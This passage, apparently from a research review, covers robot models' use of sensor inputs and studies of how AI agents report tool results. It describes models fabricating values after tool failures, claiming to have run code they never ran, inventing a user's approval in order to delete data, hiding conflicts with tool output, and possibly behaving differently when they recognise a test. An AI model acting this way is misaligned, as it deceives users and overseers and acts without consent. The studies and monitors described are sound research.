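Cui and colleagues applied the same idea to proprioception. LIBERO-RIG changes the robot's hardware instead of the task, for example by moving a camera or wearing down the gripper pads. One of its eleven tests adds random errors to the hand pose that the model receives. These errors have a standard deviation of up to 5 cm in position and 8 degrees in rotation. The controller that moves the arm still gets the true readings. The table shows success rates with no added errors and with the largest errors.

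| Model | Receives the hand pose | Without errors | With the largest errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORA | No | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| MolmoAct | No | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| π0.5 | Yes | 96.9% | 96.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Yes | 96.6% | 94.7% |
| X-VLA | Yes | 97.6% | 77.7% |

The success rates of NORA, MolmoAct and π0.5 did not fall when the sensor was broken. For NORA and MolmoAct, this doesn't show that they can cope with a broken sensor, because the code that runs them never passes the hand pose to the network. LingBot-VA never receives the hand pose either, yet its success rate rose by 2.2 points on the one group of tasks it could run, and Cui and colleagues couldn't explain why. OpenVLA-OFT's loss of 1.9 points is smaller than that unexplained change, so it is too small to interpret.

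For models that do receive the readings, the first movement is more informative than the success rate. Before the arm has moved, the images are the same whether or not the pose contains errors. Any change in the first movement beyond the model's ordinary random variation must therefore come from the pose:

change = ‖ a(images, instruction, pose + error) − a(images, instruction, pose) ‖

Here *a* is the first movement, a list of seven numbers, and the bars stand for the length of the difference between the two lists. Later movements are less useful because the cameras also record different images once the arm takes a different path.

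π0.5's first movement changed by 0.019. The model starts from random numbers, and its movements vary by the same amount when nothing in the input changes, so the test detected no dependence on the hand pose. OpenVLA-OFT's first movement changed by 0.023 under the largest errors, about 7% of the size of a typical movement. X-VLA's changed by 0.436. X-VLA outputs the position the hand should reach, while the others output a change from the current position, so the figures may not be on quite the same scale. Its loss of 20 points in success confirms that it uses the readings.

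A robot can thus be robust to a broken sensor because it never used the sensor, and such a model can even rank highly for robustness. Cui and colleagues shifted and twisted the wrist camera by five different amounts. NORA came second of the eight models they ranked because it doesn't use a wrist camera. It succeeded in 84% of attempts on average, compared with 67% for π0.5. NORA came last when they moved the main camera, the only one it has.

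A robot can still depend on its sensors even when errors in the hand pose have little effect on its model. When Cui and colleagues gave errors of 2 cm to both the model and the controller that moves the arm, OpenVLA-OFT's success on one group of tasks fell to 47%, compared with 96% when only the model received them. A real fault in a joint sensor would probably affect both the model and the controller.

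### Removing an input and falsifying it

Removing an input can make it look unused when the model has another source for the same information. RageVLA receives camera images and a list of the objects and their positions. When Singh and Kanjilal removed the list, the model's success in the usual layouts stayed at 96.5%. When they kept the list but gave each object another object's position, success fell to 21.5%, even though the images were still correct. The model therefore relied heavily on the list when it was available, even though it could work without it. Deleting and editing documents can lead to different conclusions about citations for much the same reason.

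Another benchmark contradicts the LIBERO-RIG results. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with 22 disturbances, including errors in the reported hand pose. With these errors, every model kept 29% to 51% of its undisturbed success, including π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, which had barely reacted in LIBERO-RIG. When Chen and colleagues replaced all the body readings with zeros, OpenVLA-OFT kept 7% of its success, whereas random or frozen hand poses had not reduced its success in Cui and colleagues' test.

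The disturbances differed. Chen and colleagues used rotation errors of up to 15 degrees, and a row of zeros may be further from anything in the training data than a frozen reading. Something else may also have lowered success in all of their disturbed runs. Their least harmful disturbance, extra objects on the table, still left the models with only 78% of their undisturbed success on average, while the mildest changes in LIBERO-RIG lowered success by less than 2%. If the pose errors also reached the controller, they would have spoiled the movements even of models that ignore the hand pose. Recording the first movement in Chen and colleagues' set-up would help to show whether this happened, because an unchanged first movement followed by a failed task would suggest that the errors had reached the controller.

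## Reporting what a tool returned, and what it did not

The software that runs an AI model's tools can log every call and return, so anyone with the log can compare what the tool returned with what the model reported. The pharmacist who asked about vaccine boxes normally sees only the reply. If the assistant answers "fourteen", it may have made up the number without querying the stock system, or queried the system but answered from memory. It may also have copied the number wrongly, read it from the wrong file, or made it up after the query failed.

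*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models while disturbing the tool descriptions, the user's request, the tool's output or the environment the tools ran in. Disturbing the output did the most damage.

### Claiming a result without making a call

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run Python code, although it had no tool for running code. When users questioned the results, it made up further details, such as a laptop it had supposedly run the code on.

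Anthropic has since tested its models for similar behaviour. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises the results in the April 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's tests) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic used 500 prompts that required a tool the model didn't have and 500 that referred to missing context. Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything in 84.8% of the missing-tool cases, compared with 26.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.6, and in 93.8% of the missing-context cases.

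Models can also invent a result when the tool is available. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) reports that two small open models, GLM-4 9B and Mistral 7B, never completed a tool call on the tasks that needed one. In several cases they still gave a plausible value and attributed it to the tool, writing "Per" followed by the tool's name. Mistral may have attempted some calls that the test software failed to recognise.

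### Making the call and ignoring the result

Soni's main comparison tests 19 other models on 750 tasks that need a tool and 250 that don't, in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. The tools are simulated, and each returns a value that differs from what a model would probably remember, so a model that reports the returned value almost certainly took it from the tool. A simple program and two language models labelled each response, and the majority label counted. The table shows six of the models, and its last column covers the tasks that needed no tool.

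| Model | Used the result correctly | Made no call | Ignored the result | Added invented details | Called a tool needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
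| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

For every model except Llama 3.1 8B, the most common failure was not calling a tool. This category includes answering from memory, so it doesn't always involve a false claim about a tool. When the models did make the call, Grok 4.3 used the result correctly 98% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, and Llama 3.1 8B 60%. The two higher figures fit the earlier finding that large models nearly always follow a document that contradicts their memory.

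Calling tools more readily doesn't solve the problem. Llama 3.1 8B called a tool for almost every question that didn't need one, but still called none for a fifth of the tasks that did need one.

Models ignored financial results most often. Excluding the two Llama models, the median rate was 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that models may use remembered share prices and market values instead of the returned ones. But these rates come from the labelling program alone, which can reject a correct answer if the value is written differently. The program and the two judging models also agreed least often in finance, so differences in how models write large sums may explain part of the gap.

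### Changing values while copying them

In *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, Hoang studied a travel assistant that received a list of flights from its tools and only had to present it. Hoang ran each of 50 queries in four ways. In the three versions where the model rewrote the list, between 11% and 13% of the fields no longer matched the original. Errors included wrong times, abbreviated names and missing rows, and nothing warned the user about them. The overall rate is a poor guide to the harm because it counts an abbreviated airline name, which is usually harmless, the same as a wrong departure time, which can make someone miss a flight.

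In the fourth version, the software sent the tool's data straight to the user's screen alongside the model's text. Every field was correct by design because the model never rewrote the data. The reply also arrived 3.8 times faster than when the model wrote the list in Markdown, a simple text format. This works well for a list of flights, but a model that has to compare fares or recommend a connection must still state some of the values itself.

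### Reading the wrong copy

Some tools return more text than fits comfortably in the context, so the software saves the output to a file and the model opens the parts it needs. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, found that this can lower accuracy even when the model has already produced the right result. They gave models 158 multiple-choice questions about water chemistry, along with PHREEQC, a program that simulates it. PHREEQC writes a report of each simulation, and the model can request a second file that lists quantities it chooses, with the same values given to more digits.

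One question asked for the pH after a reaction. The report gave 2.751, which was one of the options, and the second file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 opened only the second file, truncated the number to 2.750 and chose that option instead.

PHREEQC always produces the same output from the same input, so Zhang and colleagues could re-run all 11,007 simulations that the models had requested and find the step at which each answer went wrong. They broke accuracy down as

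accuracy = p · s · c + u,

where *p* is the share of runs in which the model's simulation produced the right value, *s* is how often the model then saw that value, and *c* is how often it answered with it after seeing it. The remaining term, *u*, covers correct answers from models that hadn't seen the value, such as lucky guesses. The table gives the figures for GPT-5.2 on questions with numerical answers.

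| How GPT-5.2 received the report | Produced the value (*p*) | Saw it (*s*) | Answered with it (*c*) | *p · s · c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the context | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% | 60% |
| As a file with a table of contents | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% | 47% |
| As a file, with an instruction to use the report | 63.1% | 95.4% | 98.8% | 59% |

GPT-5.2 computed the right value about equally often in all three cases. When it received the report as a file, it did not open it in 60% of runs and usually read the second file. To rule out differences in the simulations, Zhang and colleagues stopped GPT-5.2 after a successful simulation and continued the same run both ways. Accuracy was 71.2% with the report in the context and 61.8% with the file.

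Telling GPT-5.2 how to round didn't help. It still chose the wrong option in 17 of the 25 cases where cutting off digits led to one. The instruction to use the report did help, but it also included a warning that the longer numbers could match a neighbouring option. Putting reports in the context whenever they fitted worked about as well without that warning, which suggests that the main problem was the choice of file.

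The effect varied between models. GPT-5.4 also skipped the report in about four runs out of ten, but its overall accuracy didn't fall, partly because its simulations produced the right value more often in this set-up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped the report in about one run in ten, and its accuracy didn't fall either. The questions also make copying errors matter more, because the options often differ only in the last digit. For many practical purposes, 2.750 and 2.751 would be the same answer.

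### Inventing a value after the tool fails

A tool failure is signalled if the tool returns an error, such as a timeout, and unsignalled if it returns a success status but no usable value. Sethi and colleagues tested both kinds with 1,024 questions about 16 fictional systems, including bank accounts, warehouses and medical records. Each question asked for an exact value that the model could get only from a tool. The model had to call the tool, which returned the same unusable data on every attempt. The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model well behind the leading models of late 2026.

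The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned. Gemini 2.5 Pro then gave each response one of four labels, illustrated here with the earlier example of a balance returned as "#Zx!!":

- An honest report withholds the balance and explains that the tool returned something unreadable.
- An unfaithful refusal withholds it for a false reason, such as "I am not able to access account balances", when that is exactly what the tool is for.
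- A hedged response gives a balance but warns that it may be wrong.
- A fabrication gives a balance without a warning, which includes repeating "#Zx!!" as if it were the answer.

Sethi and colleagues count unfaithful refusals and fabrications as dishonest. Their main analysis leaves out 336 questions that asked for something the tool doesn't provide, because a refusal that said so would be true. Of the remaining 688 responses, 97 (14.1%) were dishonest, and all but one of those were fabrications. Hedging occurred once in 5,111 responses across the different tests.

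Each type of failure occurred in 86 of the 688 questions:

| What the tool returned | Marked as | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" instead of the value | Success | 45.3% |
| Unreadable characters | Success | 23.3% |
| Outdated data or an unavailable value | Success | 18.6% |
| Data without the field needed | Success | 14.0% |
| Nothing | Success | 8.1% |
| Data cut off before the value | Success | 3.5% |
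| Server error | Error | 0% |
| Timeout | Error | 0% |

The model was always honest about signalled tool failures. It was dishonest about 18.8% of unsignalled ones on average, and the rate was highest when a placeholder or garbled text appeared in place of the value.

The highest rate needs careful interpretation because Sethi and colleagues count repeating a placeholder as fabrication, along with inventing an amount. "The balance is [REDACTED]" is a poor answer, but it wouldn't make anyone believe in a false balance, so the rates overstate how often a user would receive a believable false number.

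The instruction to rely on the tool made fabrication more common, raising the rate in Gemini 2.5 Flash from 8.4% to 14.0%. It also raised the rate in three other models, including OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, by 6 to 17 percentage points. Models responded similarly when researchers told them to base their statements on a missing image. Telling a model to use an input seems to discourage it from saying that the input is unusable.

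Developers often build agents, models that work through a task by calling tools, with ready-made software that supplies its own system prompt. Sethi and colleagues read the prompts of nine such products and found no instructions for what to do when a tool fails. They tested three of these prompts, and CrewAI's led to the highest rate of dishonest responses, 24.7%.

### Asking for a status line

Sethi and colleagues then added an instruction to print either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" on a line before the answer, and to choose FAILED whenever the tool hadn't returned a usable value. Dishonest responses fell from 97 to 6 (0.87%). Ninety-two responses improved and one got worse.

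Two instructions that told the model to check what the tool returned, but gave it no way to declare failure, left the rate at 4.5% and 6.5%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that giving the model a named alternative to answering is what matters. However, the successful instruction also listed most of the failures in the test: errors, empty results, redacted placeholders, unreadable text and data of the wrong shape. That list may itself have helped, so the comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of the named alternative.

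The status line worked less well with other prompts. It reduced the rate from 28.3% to 6.1% with CrewAI's prompt on half of the systems, from 13.4% to 3.6% with LlamaIndex's, and from 12.1% to 5.8% with smolagents'. Every tool return in the test was unusable, so the results don't show how often the instruction leads a model to reject good data.

Ordinary software can read the line and stop a failed answer before it reaches anyone. In four sets of responses, at least 99.69% of those marked FAILED were honest reports. When the model left the line out, it fabricated a value 46% to 49% of the time, so a missing line is also a useful warning. Sethi and colleagues also suggest, but haven't tested, having software check each return and flag any unsignalled failure before the model receives it.

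### When a tool fails partway through a task

A model with one question and one tool can do little when the tool fails except answer anyway or report the failure. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) used 30 longer tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. They caused nine kinds of fault, such as a locked database or a file the agent had no permission to read, and designed each task so that the agent could reach the answer another way. The results cover 2,100 runs by four agents.

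The agents gave the right answer in 18.9% (Llama 3.1 8B) to 67.6% (DeepSeek-V4) of runs, and 5.5% to 25.9% of runs ended in what Kaynar and colleagues call fabrication. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right nearly as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, in 19.0% of runs.

Agents fabricated most often when a tool returned partial data, doing so in 38.3% of runs. In one case, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table without an error message. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion", because the agent accepts faulty data at once and builds its answer on it. In 91% of runs with partial or garbled data, agents repeated the call no more than once. In a separate test that varied only the content of the faulty return, the fabrication rate was 35.2% with partial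 data and 16.0% with a message that the data was unavailable.

The $32,000 figure is a different kind of error from an invented bank balance. It correctly totals the rows the tool returned, so the fault is mostly in the input. Tool outputs that are plausible but false cause the same problem.

Kaynar and colleagues found that signalled failures also led to false answers, in 15.3% of runs with a permission error and 14.7% of runs with a timeout, while Sethi and colleagues found none. Kaynar and colleagues used longer tasks, which gave agents more chances to go wrong after the failure. They also counted as false any wrong answer stated as fact, including ordinary mistakes, and didn't report how often agents made such mistakes when no tool failed.

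They tried several ways to change the agents' behaviour. The most elaborate was a monitor, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the run after an error and could advise the agent. Before the agent submitted its answer, a program checked whether the main values appeared in any tool's output and recalculated simple totals. Claude then checked whether the agent had answered the right question. If a check failed, the agent got one chance to revise. The table shows how often runs ended in fabrication.

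| Set-up | All faults | Partial returns |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 17.3% | 38.3% |
| Agent acts without written reasoning | 25.6% | 52% |
| Instruction not to fabricate | 13.7% | 40% |
| Monitor, with only the program checking the answer | 13.4% | 40.7% |
| Full monitor | 10.8% | 32.1% |

The full monitor also raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. Some of that gain may have come from the advice, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 was stronger than any of the agents. An early version of the monitor just asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. It rejected 118 answers, of which 39 were correct and only 46 were wrong, so Kaynar and colleagues moved most of the checking into a program.

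The monitor helped much less with partial returns. It activated only after an error message, so it did nothing in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault. The program's checks can't catch these errors either, because a total computed from a partial set of rows still matches the rows the agent received. Detecting the errors would require other information, such as the number of rows the table should have.

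### Misreporting in leading models

Most of the models in these experiments are small or old. For more capable models, much of the evidence comes from their developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two sets of safeguards, describes a classifier that checked training episodes for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. It flagged 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6, on tasks that both models had trained on. The classifier flags only clear cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

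Anthropic also measures "input hallucination", inventing or seriously misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier user messages. The scores come from about 4,100 sessions in which other Claude models put the tested model in simulated situations and Claude Mythos 5 scored its behaviour. Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs significantly less than earlier Claude models and made fewer false claims to have finished a task. The scores are averages over widely varied sessions, many of which gave the tested model little opportunity for this kind of error, so they are useful for comparing models but aren't error rates.

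Anthropic also found some cases in its own use of the model. In one, Fable 5.1 needed the user's explicit approval before deleting something, so it quoted a message that the user had never written. The model worked around restrictions like this in less than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored. These cases can still be serious, because an invented approval can lead the model to delete something without the user's consent.

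Scores from simulated sessions are harder to trust if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema discusses the November system card for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the simulated sessions, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal states linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, the card gives little information about whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, so nobody can tell how far to adjust the scores.

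### Deception or failed inference

Sethi and colleagues call false reports dishonest, but they measured only what the model said. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) distinguishes accuracy, whether a model's beliefs match the facts, from honesty, whether its statements match its beliefs. A model that mistakes garbled tool output for a balance is inaccurate. To be dishonest, it would have to recognise that the output contains no balance and state one anyway.

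Anthropic's results suggest that how accurately a model reports its inputs can change separately from how honest it is in what it asserts. Mythos 5.1 misreported its inputs less often than earlier models, but it was less honest than other recent Claude models on the MASK benchmark. When a system prompt pushed it to, it more often asserted things it had recognised as false, such as the claim that the Moon landing was faked.

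When a tool fails without reporting an error, most fabrication seems to happen because the model doesn't infer that something went wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash never fabricated a value when the tool returned an explicit error, which would be odd if it were trying to hide failures. In experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, an instruction not to fabricate reduced false answers after permission errors from 15% to 6% but didn't reduce them after partial returns. An agent that hasn't noticed missing rows has no reason to think the instruction applies. Agents also fabricated more often when they acted without written reasoning, which gives them a chance to notice the problem.

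With the added status line instruction, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave honest reports in nearly all the cases where it had previously fabricated a value, although the tool returns were the same. This shows that the model could often identify the failures but didn't reliably do so unless the prompt asked.

The case for deception is stronger when a model claims to have run something it never ran, because there was no output to misread. Halstead and Westover asked OpenAI's o3-mini, an early reasoning model, to execute a piece of code exactly as written, which it could not do. They argue that the model's written reasoning often shows intentional deception in response to requests like this, and that OpenAI's training method may encourage such deception.

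Anthropic describes a similar case in which an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game. The model had no way to run code, but it wrote "In my runs v2 wins decisively" about one of its two strategies. Anthropic used a second network to translate the model's internal states at those words into plain language. According to the translations, the model "never actually ran it in the session" and the passage was fabricated.

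If the translations are accurate, the model internally represented the claim as false while making it. But the second network can make mistakes, and the case can't show how common this is because Anthropic mostly applied the method to conversations it had already flagged as concerning. Even an accurate translation would show only that the model represented the result as invented, not that it aimed to mislead the user. It could have been imitating how testing notes usually read.

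A simple experiment could help separate the two explanations for why a model states a value after a tool fails. Researchers could copy the conversation up to and including the tool's return, then ask the model only whether the return contains that value. If the model answers yes, it has misread the return. If it reliably answers no but still states the value when asked the original question, misreading can't be the explanation, and clearer error messages alone might not solve the problem.

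## When a tool returns a wrong answer

Suppose a fault in the pharmacist's stock system makes it return 40 when only 14 boxes of vaccine are on the shelf. If an assistant replies "forty", its claim is supported by its input and depends on it, but is false. The assistant had no way to know, because it didn't learn the number of boxes in training. If a calculator returns 5 for two plus two, however, the model can catch the error using what it learned in training.

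*Tools Fail* (2024) called errors of this kind "silent" because no error message comes with them, and tested whether models noticed them in the output of a broken calculator. Silent errors also occur when nobody introduces them deliberately. In one case described in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a model remembered an identifier correctly, but a web search returned a wrong one, which a coding agent then used to calculate the final answer.

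### Three tools with planted errors

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models three kinds of tool and altered what the tools returned. The first was web search, with 418 factual questions. One question was about the first animal to orbit the Earth, and all 14 models could answer "Laika" without a tool. With the search tool, the test ran as follows:

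1. The model wrote a query, and a real search engine returned up to five results.
2. Another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rewrote the results so that they named Albert II, a monkey that reached space in 1949 but never went into orbit. Software dropped any result that still contained the right answer.
3. The model could search again, but the new results went through the same process.
4. The model gave its final answer, which for several models was now "Albert II".

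The second tool was a sub-agent, another model that the main model can send tasks to. The main model had to summarise three named documents, and the sub-agent returned a five-sentence summary of each but not the document. Yang and colleagues replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one. For example, in the altered summary of *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, the network used convolution, an older technique, instead of attention.

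The third tool ran Python code for 300 arithmetic problems. Software then multiplied or divided every number in the output by 1 + *p*/100, with *p* drawn between 1 and 100, and reversed the sign in half of the problems. For example, the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5 is 7.047, so with *p* = 20 the tool would return 8.456 or 5.872, or either number with a minus sign. A model can rule out all four answers without a tool, because 2.5⁷ is about 610 and 2.5⁸ is about 1,526, so the correct answer is a little above 7.

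Yang and colleagues report two measures. The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the false content reached the final answer, counting only runs in which the tool returned it. The override rate is the same share, but only for questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. This restriction excludes most cases where the model had no better information than the tool's output.

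### How often the false content reached the answer

The table gives averages over the 14 models.

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Models varied widely around these averages, especially in arithmetic. GPT-5.4 nano solved 93.6% of the problems by itself, yet replaced its correct answer with the tool's wrong one in 60.2% of cases. Muse Glimmer-30B, which was about as good at arithmetic, did so in only 4.7%.

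Models rejected absurd values more often than plausible ones, but still accepted some. When search results gave the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, models adopted it 12.6% of the time. In arithmetic, they abandoned about half of their correct answers when the false number had the right sign and 15.5% when the sign was reversed.

Yang and colleagues also ran four other models on 90 of the search questions: Grok 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. Adoption ranged from 48.9% to 59.3% and override from 33.3% to 40.0%. These stronger models resisted more often than the other 14 did on average, but the sample is too small to rank them. For example, the 95% confidence interval for Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 13.6% to 54.5%. None of the four is its developer's latest model.

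The results of the search test don't clearly show poor judgement, because the researchers had removed the right answer from everything the model could find. Real searches usually turn up some pages that disagree. A person who looked up Laika and found only pages naming Albert II might also change their answer. Still, the override rate for facts that never change, which a search result can't be updating, was 53.9%, almost the same as for facts that change quickly (56.1%).

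A high override rate can even reflect good judgement. In another test, seven models answered multiple-choice questions about long texts they could access only through a sub-agent's report. When one decisive sentence in the report was changed, the override rate reached 91.9%. But without the report, the models averaged only 40.3% on these four-option questions, so many of their "known" answers must have been guesses. Trusting a report over a guess is sensible, and the models scored 99.2% when the reports were correct.

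Arithmetic gives the clearest evidence of overreliance on tools, because the models could have worked out the right answers themselves and those answers don't change over time. But the system prompt said "Use the tool to solve the problem", so some models may have taken this to mean they had to report the tool's number.

Errors also combine when one tool's output feeds another. Yang and colleagues gave six models 54 tasks that required looking up a fact and then using it in a calculation. Accuracy was above 98% when the tools returned correct results and fell to between 19.8% and 26.2% when both returned false ones.

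### Writing the right value and giving the wrong one

Models often reacted to a tool's false output before adopting it. Nearly all of them called the code executor more often when its output was false. Full written reasoning is available for two Qwen models. In the arithmetic runs where these models went on to adopt the false number, their reasoning mentioned a conflict or problem in 87.9% and 96.0% of runs, respectively, and contained the correct value in 73.0% and 64.2%.

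The final answers rarely mentioned this. In those runs, the smaller Qwen model's answers never included a warning to the user, and 6.9% of the larger model's did. Across all 14 models, 4.2% of the answers that adopted false search results or calculations included a warning, and most of those warnings came from Muse.

Some of the mentions of conflict concerned only formatting or rounding, and a model that writes down the right value may still conclude that the error was its own and not the tool's. Deferring to the tool would then be a mistake about which source to trust, but the user would still want to know that the two answers differed. The reasoning of the GPT and Gemini models mentioned the right value less often, but their developers release only summaries of it, so the full reasoning may mention it more often than the summaries do.

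*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) also measured whether models noticed tool errors. In 1,920 trials, six models treated the tool as having a problem 91.3% of the time when it returned an error message and 58.8% of the time when it returned a plausible wrong value. They reported problems in 26.8% of trials where there were none, so the 58.8% figure overstates how often they recognised false values.

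A tool that seems to check data can lead a model to report bad data as verified. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gave eleven models a spatially impossible record, and none of them questioned it. Gemini 3 Flash called a verification tool that doesn't check whether locations are plausible, then reported that the timestamps "have been verified and are in full alignment".

### The same content from a user or a document

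Yang and colleagues then gave six of the models the same false content in other ways. In one version, the user supplied it with an introduction such as "Here's what I found online." In another, it appeared under the heading "Context", much as a retrieved document would.

For summaries, adoption ranged only from 36.7% to 39.0%, whether the false content was presented as a document or came from the tool or the user. Models adopted false search results slightly more often when they were presented as documents (82.7%) than when they came from the tool (75.4%) or the user (77.4%). Gemma 4 31B adopted them much more often from the user (83.7%) than from the tool (66.0%).

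In arithmetic, by contrast, models adopted 40.2% of the false numbers from the code executor, but only 1.8% from the user and 3.8% from the context. The same six models could therefore reject nearly all of these numbers. Their trust in a computer's arithmetic, which is usually justified, may explain the gap. But the versions also differed in whether the model could call a tool. Without one, a model has to do the calculation itself, which gives it an answer to compare with the number supplied.

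### Instructions to doubt the tool

Yang and colleagues tested three additions to the system prompt. They instructed the model to compare the tool's result with what it already knew ("compare"), to make one different check if the two conflicted ("verify"), and to explain any conflict to the user ("disclose"). Each cell below gives accuracy when the tool's results were correct, then how often the models adopted false results, averaged over six models.

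| Tool | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 94.2% / 75.4% | 90.9% / 67.6% | 94.2% / 70.0% | 93.3% / 72.0% |
| Sub-agent | 68.1% / 39.0% | 63.7% / 29.3% | 69.9% / 35.2% | 66.4% / 38.0% |
| Code executor | 99.8% / 40.2% | 100% / 31.2% | 99.9% / 30.4% | 99.9% / 38.6% |

Whether "compare" is worth its cost depends on how often the tool is wrong. With summaries, it lost 4.4 points of accuracy on true returns and avoided 9.7 points of adoption on false ones. If *f* is the share of returns that are false and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the instruction helps only when

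9.7 · f > 4.4 · (1 − f),

that is, when more than 31% of returns are false. Few developers would keep using a tool that bad.

In web search, the "compare" instruction lowered Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 90.7% to 71.5% when the search results were correct, while the other five models barely changed. Qwen3-30B also received the planted answer on only 204 of the 418 questions, compared with about 378 per run without the instruction. The instruction seems to have led it to skip the search.

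Yang and colleagues recommend "verify", which did not reduce accuracy on average, though it can require extra calls. With summaries, it lowered adoption from 54.9% to 37.2% in GPT-OSS-20B but raised it from 42.2% to 49.1% in Qwen3-30B. The test limited what checking could achieve, because a second search returned altered results and a second request to the sub-agent returned the same summary. With the code executor, a model could expose the fault by running a sum whose answer it already knew. For example, if the software multiplied every result by 1.2, two plus two would come back as 4.8. This may be why "verify" helped most with the code executor. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, however, an instruction to check after every call did not close the gap between declared errors and wrong values.

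The small effect of "disclose" on adoption is a poor measure of its value, because an answer that settles on the false number but explains the conflict still counts as adoption, even though it leaves the user much better informed.

### Labels, training and steering

A tool's provider can attach a label to each result. Yang and colleagues labeled false search results as having high or low reliability and told the models to consider the labels. The models adopted the false results 70.3% of the time with a "low" label and 74.9% with a "high" label, compared with 75.4% without a label. Naming a source, such as Reuters or Reddit, lowered adoption by 3 to 4 percentage points, regardless of the source. Labels had no significant effect when the models weren't told to consider them. The test covered only false results, so it doesn't show how many true results a model would reject because of a "low"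 label. The provider would also need a way to tell which results should be labeled "low".

Further training did no better. The researchers tried several methods on three open models:

- Training on examples of successful answers made GPT-OSS-20B worse in both respects. Its accuracy with correct results fell by 11.0 points and its adoption of false ones rose by 12.1. Adding examples in which a model resisted a false result didn't fix this.
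- Training on pairs of answers, with the one that resisted the false result marked as better, lowered adoption in all three models. The largest fall was 4.7 points, in Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy with correct results fell by 1.7 points.
- Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, whether the results were true or false, left accuracy almost unchanged. Adoption fell by 2.5 points in Qwen3-30B and rose slightly in the other two.

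These training runs were small, with only 327 pairs for the second method, so the results are weak evidence about what a developer could achieve with far more data.

The last remedy acts on the network's internal states. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the state just after the code executor returned its first result, using only runs in which the model went on to accept the number. The classifier could distinguish correct results from wrong ones almost perfectly in all three models. As with the authority of a statement in a prompt, the fact that a classifier can detect the difference doesn't show that the models use it.

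They then steered the models with the average difference between the states after false and true returns. On 100 test problems, a small multiple of this difference lowered Qwen3-30B's adoption of false returns from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy with false returns from 23% to 29%, while accuracy with true returns stayed at 100%. Four times that amount cut adoption to 3% but also cut accuracy with true returns to 10%. In Gemma 4 31B, the small multiple lowered adoption by 3 points and accuracy with false returns by 10 points. Steering in the opposite direction gave Gemma more correct answers, so the direction can't simply represent appropriate doubt.

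### How far a model should trust a tool

A model is usually right to adopt a tool's answer, since people give models tools to supply information the models lack. The six models in the prompt experiments answered about 53% of the search questions correctly from memory and 94.2% with correct search results. A model that relied on its memory whenever search results contradicted it would lose most of that gain, and it would be useless for private facts such as a pharmacy's stock.

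Too much doubt can also make a model reject true information. Storyboard18, a news site, reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince Google's Gemini 3 that the date was November 2025. The model dismissed news articles, images and screenshots of search results as fabricated. Karpathy had forgotten to switch on its search tool. After he turned the tool on, the model checked the headlines and apologised.

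Models can also ignore a correct calculation. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied open models trained to solve mathematics problems with Python. One problem asked for the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve y = ½x² − 9. The code correctly returned 17, but the model answered 18. Ignoring correct results accounted for at least 15% of each model's errors on every problem set. That figure covers only wrong answers, so it is consistent with the finding that models often defer to tools.

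Their remedy uses the model's confidence in the code it wrote. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the likeliest token at each step of the code, the confidence is

C = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n).

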